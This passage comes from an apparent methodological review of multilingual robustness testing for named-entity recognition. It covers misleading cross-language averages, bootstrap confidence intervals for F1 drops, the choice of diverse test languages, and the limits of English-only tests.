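Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues average each language's results over three tasks, except for Hindi, which has two. On those two tasks, the 580-million-parameter mT5 loses more in Spanish (3.54 points) than in Hindi (3.12), but its three-task average for Spanish is only 2.95, so it appears to lose more in Hindi. The averages for BLOOM and Falcon also cover fewer languages than those for the other models.

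Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found a much larger distortion of this kind. Ranked by its plain average, Haitian Creole was among the ten best-served languages in their data. Its only scores came from an easy dataset, and once they allowed for this it fell to 34th. Their method splits each score into separate effects:

score = overall mean + language effect + task effect + model effect + remainder

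A researcher could estimate how fragile a language is across tasks and models by replacing the score in the formula with the relative drop. However, the formula assumes that a language has the same effect in every task, which was not true of English. Adding a term for each combination of language and task would allow for this. Hu and colleagues kept the simple version because many benchmarks publish only averages over languages, and they ask researchers to publish scores for each language.

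*Average Is Not Enough* (2023) also argues against reducing a multilingual result to one number, and recommends that researchers learn enough linguistics to interpret the differences. More recent guidance covers evaluation as a whole. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) find that tests of multilingual language models lack rigour and that laboratories don't apply them consistently. They point to machine translation, where researchers developed standards for transparent reporting over decades. Uppadhyay and colleagues propose a standard evaluation card on which developers would list the datasets they used in each language. None of this guidance is specifically about altered text, but a robustness study could add the number of altered entities and the scores on clean and noisy text to the same card.

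### Confidence intervals

A drop in F1 varies with the sentences in the test set and with random choices in training. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained each model two or three times, kept the run with the best clean performance and gave no confidence intervals. In their test of users' requests, which has 1,400 sentences per language, the largest mT5 model lost 0.07 points in French and 0.71 in Hindi, a net loss of one sentence in French and ten in Hindi.

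In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with the same method and different random seeds. Accuracy on a test of which person a pronoun refers to stayed close to 62.6%, but a measure of gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Robustness may vary in the same way between models with equal clean scores.

Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples training runs and test examples together. Adapted to two languages and entity F1, it works like this:

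1. Train the tagger several times with different random seeds, and run each version on the clean and the altered text.
2. For each run and each sentence, store the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives on both texts.
3. Draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
4. Draw as many sentences as the test set contains, in the same way. Use the same draw for the clean and altered text and for every run.
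5. For each drawn run, add up the counts, calculate the two F1 scores and take the drop. Average the drops over the runs.
6. Do the same for the second language and subtract its average drop from the first. If one multilingual tagger handles both languages, use the same draw of runs for both. If the test sets are translations of each other, use the same sentence numbers too.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

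If the interval includes zero, the test doesn't show that the languages differ. Replacing the drop in step 5 with the relative drop gives an interval for that measure.

Resampling both the training runs and the test examples matters. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, resampling both gave a p-value of 0.132, which is not significant. Resampling only the test examples gave 0.053, and resampling only the training runs gave 0.005, so a researcher who ignored the uncertainty from limited test data would have reported a clear difference between the two methods.

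The proof behind the procedure covers only measures that average a score over examples, which excludes F1, although Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work more widely. Three training runs allow only ten different draws, so five or ten runs are much better. WikiANN contains many nearly identical sentences, and drawing similar sentences as a group would keep the interval from being too narrow. If the errors are random, the test should also use several altered versions of each sentence. A confidence interval cannot correct for bad labels or unequal noise.

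An average over languages needs an interval of its own. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), which tests whether models prefer grammatical sentences, gives each of L languages equal weight and combines their standard errors:

standard error of the average = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_L²) / L

The result was at most 0.50 percentage points. With five languages and a standard error of 0.3 points in each, the average has a standard error of 0.13 points. Such a precise average can still combine a large drop in one language with none in another. It also describes only the languages tested and would not predict the drop in a sixth.

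### Choosing the languages

English lacks several of the features that cause failures in other languages, such as attached vowel signs, prepositions joined to names and long case endings. A tagger could handle English typing errors perfectly without encountering these features. Adding French and Spanish to the test would not help much, since they also lack most of them.

Testing only in English can also lead developers to choose worse training data for other languages, such as Hindi. Golde and colleagues trained otherwise identical taggers on different datasets. On unaltered text, the tagger trained on a dataset covering 91 languages scored slightly lower than the others in languages with the Latin alphabet, but clearly higher in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Training on English data alone updated the vectors of only 39% of the word pieces in a multilingual vocabulary, compared with over 94%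 for the 91-language dataset.

*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) offers a systematic way to choose languages. It collects each language's grammatical features, calculates the distance between every pair and runs an algorithm that selects languages that are far apart. The framework distinguishes variety sampling, which makes the set as diverse as possible, from probability sampling, which makes the languages as independent of one another as possible. Variety sampling suits a search for failures, while probability sampling is better for estimating how common a weakness is.

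Grammatical distance alone is not enough for robustness tests, because script and the amount of available text matter as well. A small set could cover all three:

| Language | Script and form of names | Text available | Weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin, names capitalised | Very much | Dependence on capitals |
| Turkish | Latin, long endings | Moderate | Lost boundaries between name and ending |
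| Russian | Cyrillic, case endings | Much | Effects of script where text is plentiful |
| Arabic | Arabic, no capitals, attached prepositions | Much | Confusion of a preposition with part of a name |
| Hindi | Devanagari, attached vowel signs | Moderate | Damage from lost or wrong signs |
| Chinese | Characters, no spaces | Much | Errors that change half a name |
| Yoruba | Latin, with tone marks and dots | Little | Effects of scarce text without a new script |
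| Amharic | Ge'ez | Little | Rare script and scarce text together |

Comparing closely matched languages or scripts would help to explain the differences in robustness. Serbian is a good case because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a program can convert one to the other almost perfectly. Researchers could test a model on the same labelled sentences in both scripts, so that only the script and the amount of text the model had seen in it would differ. Hindi and Marathi share a script but differ in how much text is available.

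Data is hardest to find for the lower rows of the table. Uppadhyay and colleagues found the Ge'ez, Khmer and Myanmar scripts in only one to three benchmarks each. They also report that 36% of the 219 languages in their survey appear in only one dataset each, although their count of 48 languages is 22%. Either way, many languages have no second dataset for checking a surprising result. Entity recognition is better off than many tasks in this respect because it has MasakhaNER, a dataset of African languages, including Yoruba and Amharic, that was not translated from English.

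Leaving such languages out makes models look better than they are. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* translated the data for four tasks into 198 languages and found that the usual selections of languages overestimate how well language models perform in languages with little text. Machine translation is a cheap way to add languages to a test, but the paper also found that it sometimes gives misleading results. For entity recognition, the labels would also have to stay on the right words after translation.

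### How far English tests can help

All this arguably makes robustness research too expensive. English has the most labelled data, tools and annotators, and many weaknesses are shared across languages. For example, errors in names did more damage than errors in the context in all eight languages that Fetahu and colleagues tested. If a model already fails on misspelt English names, testing it in Amharic may waste money.

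The WikiANN results allow a rough check of this argument. When the nine models are ranked by relative drop, the English and French rankings have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of the agreement comes from BLOOM and Falcon, which are last in both languages. Among the other seven models, the correlation between English and French is 0.50, and between English and Turkish it is 0.21. Seven models are too few for precise figures, but the pattern is plausible. The English results were enough to pick out the two models with serious problems, but they were a poor guide to the order of the rest, even in languages that use the same alphabet.

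Cheap English tests are useful for rejecting bad models and for finding faults in a new test before anyone pays for translators and native speakers. But passing them doesn't show that a model is robust in other languages, and a failure in English may not carry over either. For example, removing capital letters did far more damage to Náplava and colleagues' English tagger than to their German one, and it would change nothing in Hindi, which has no capital letters.
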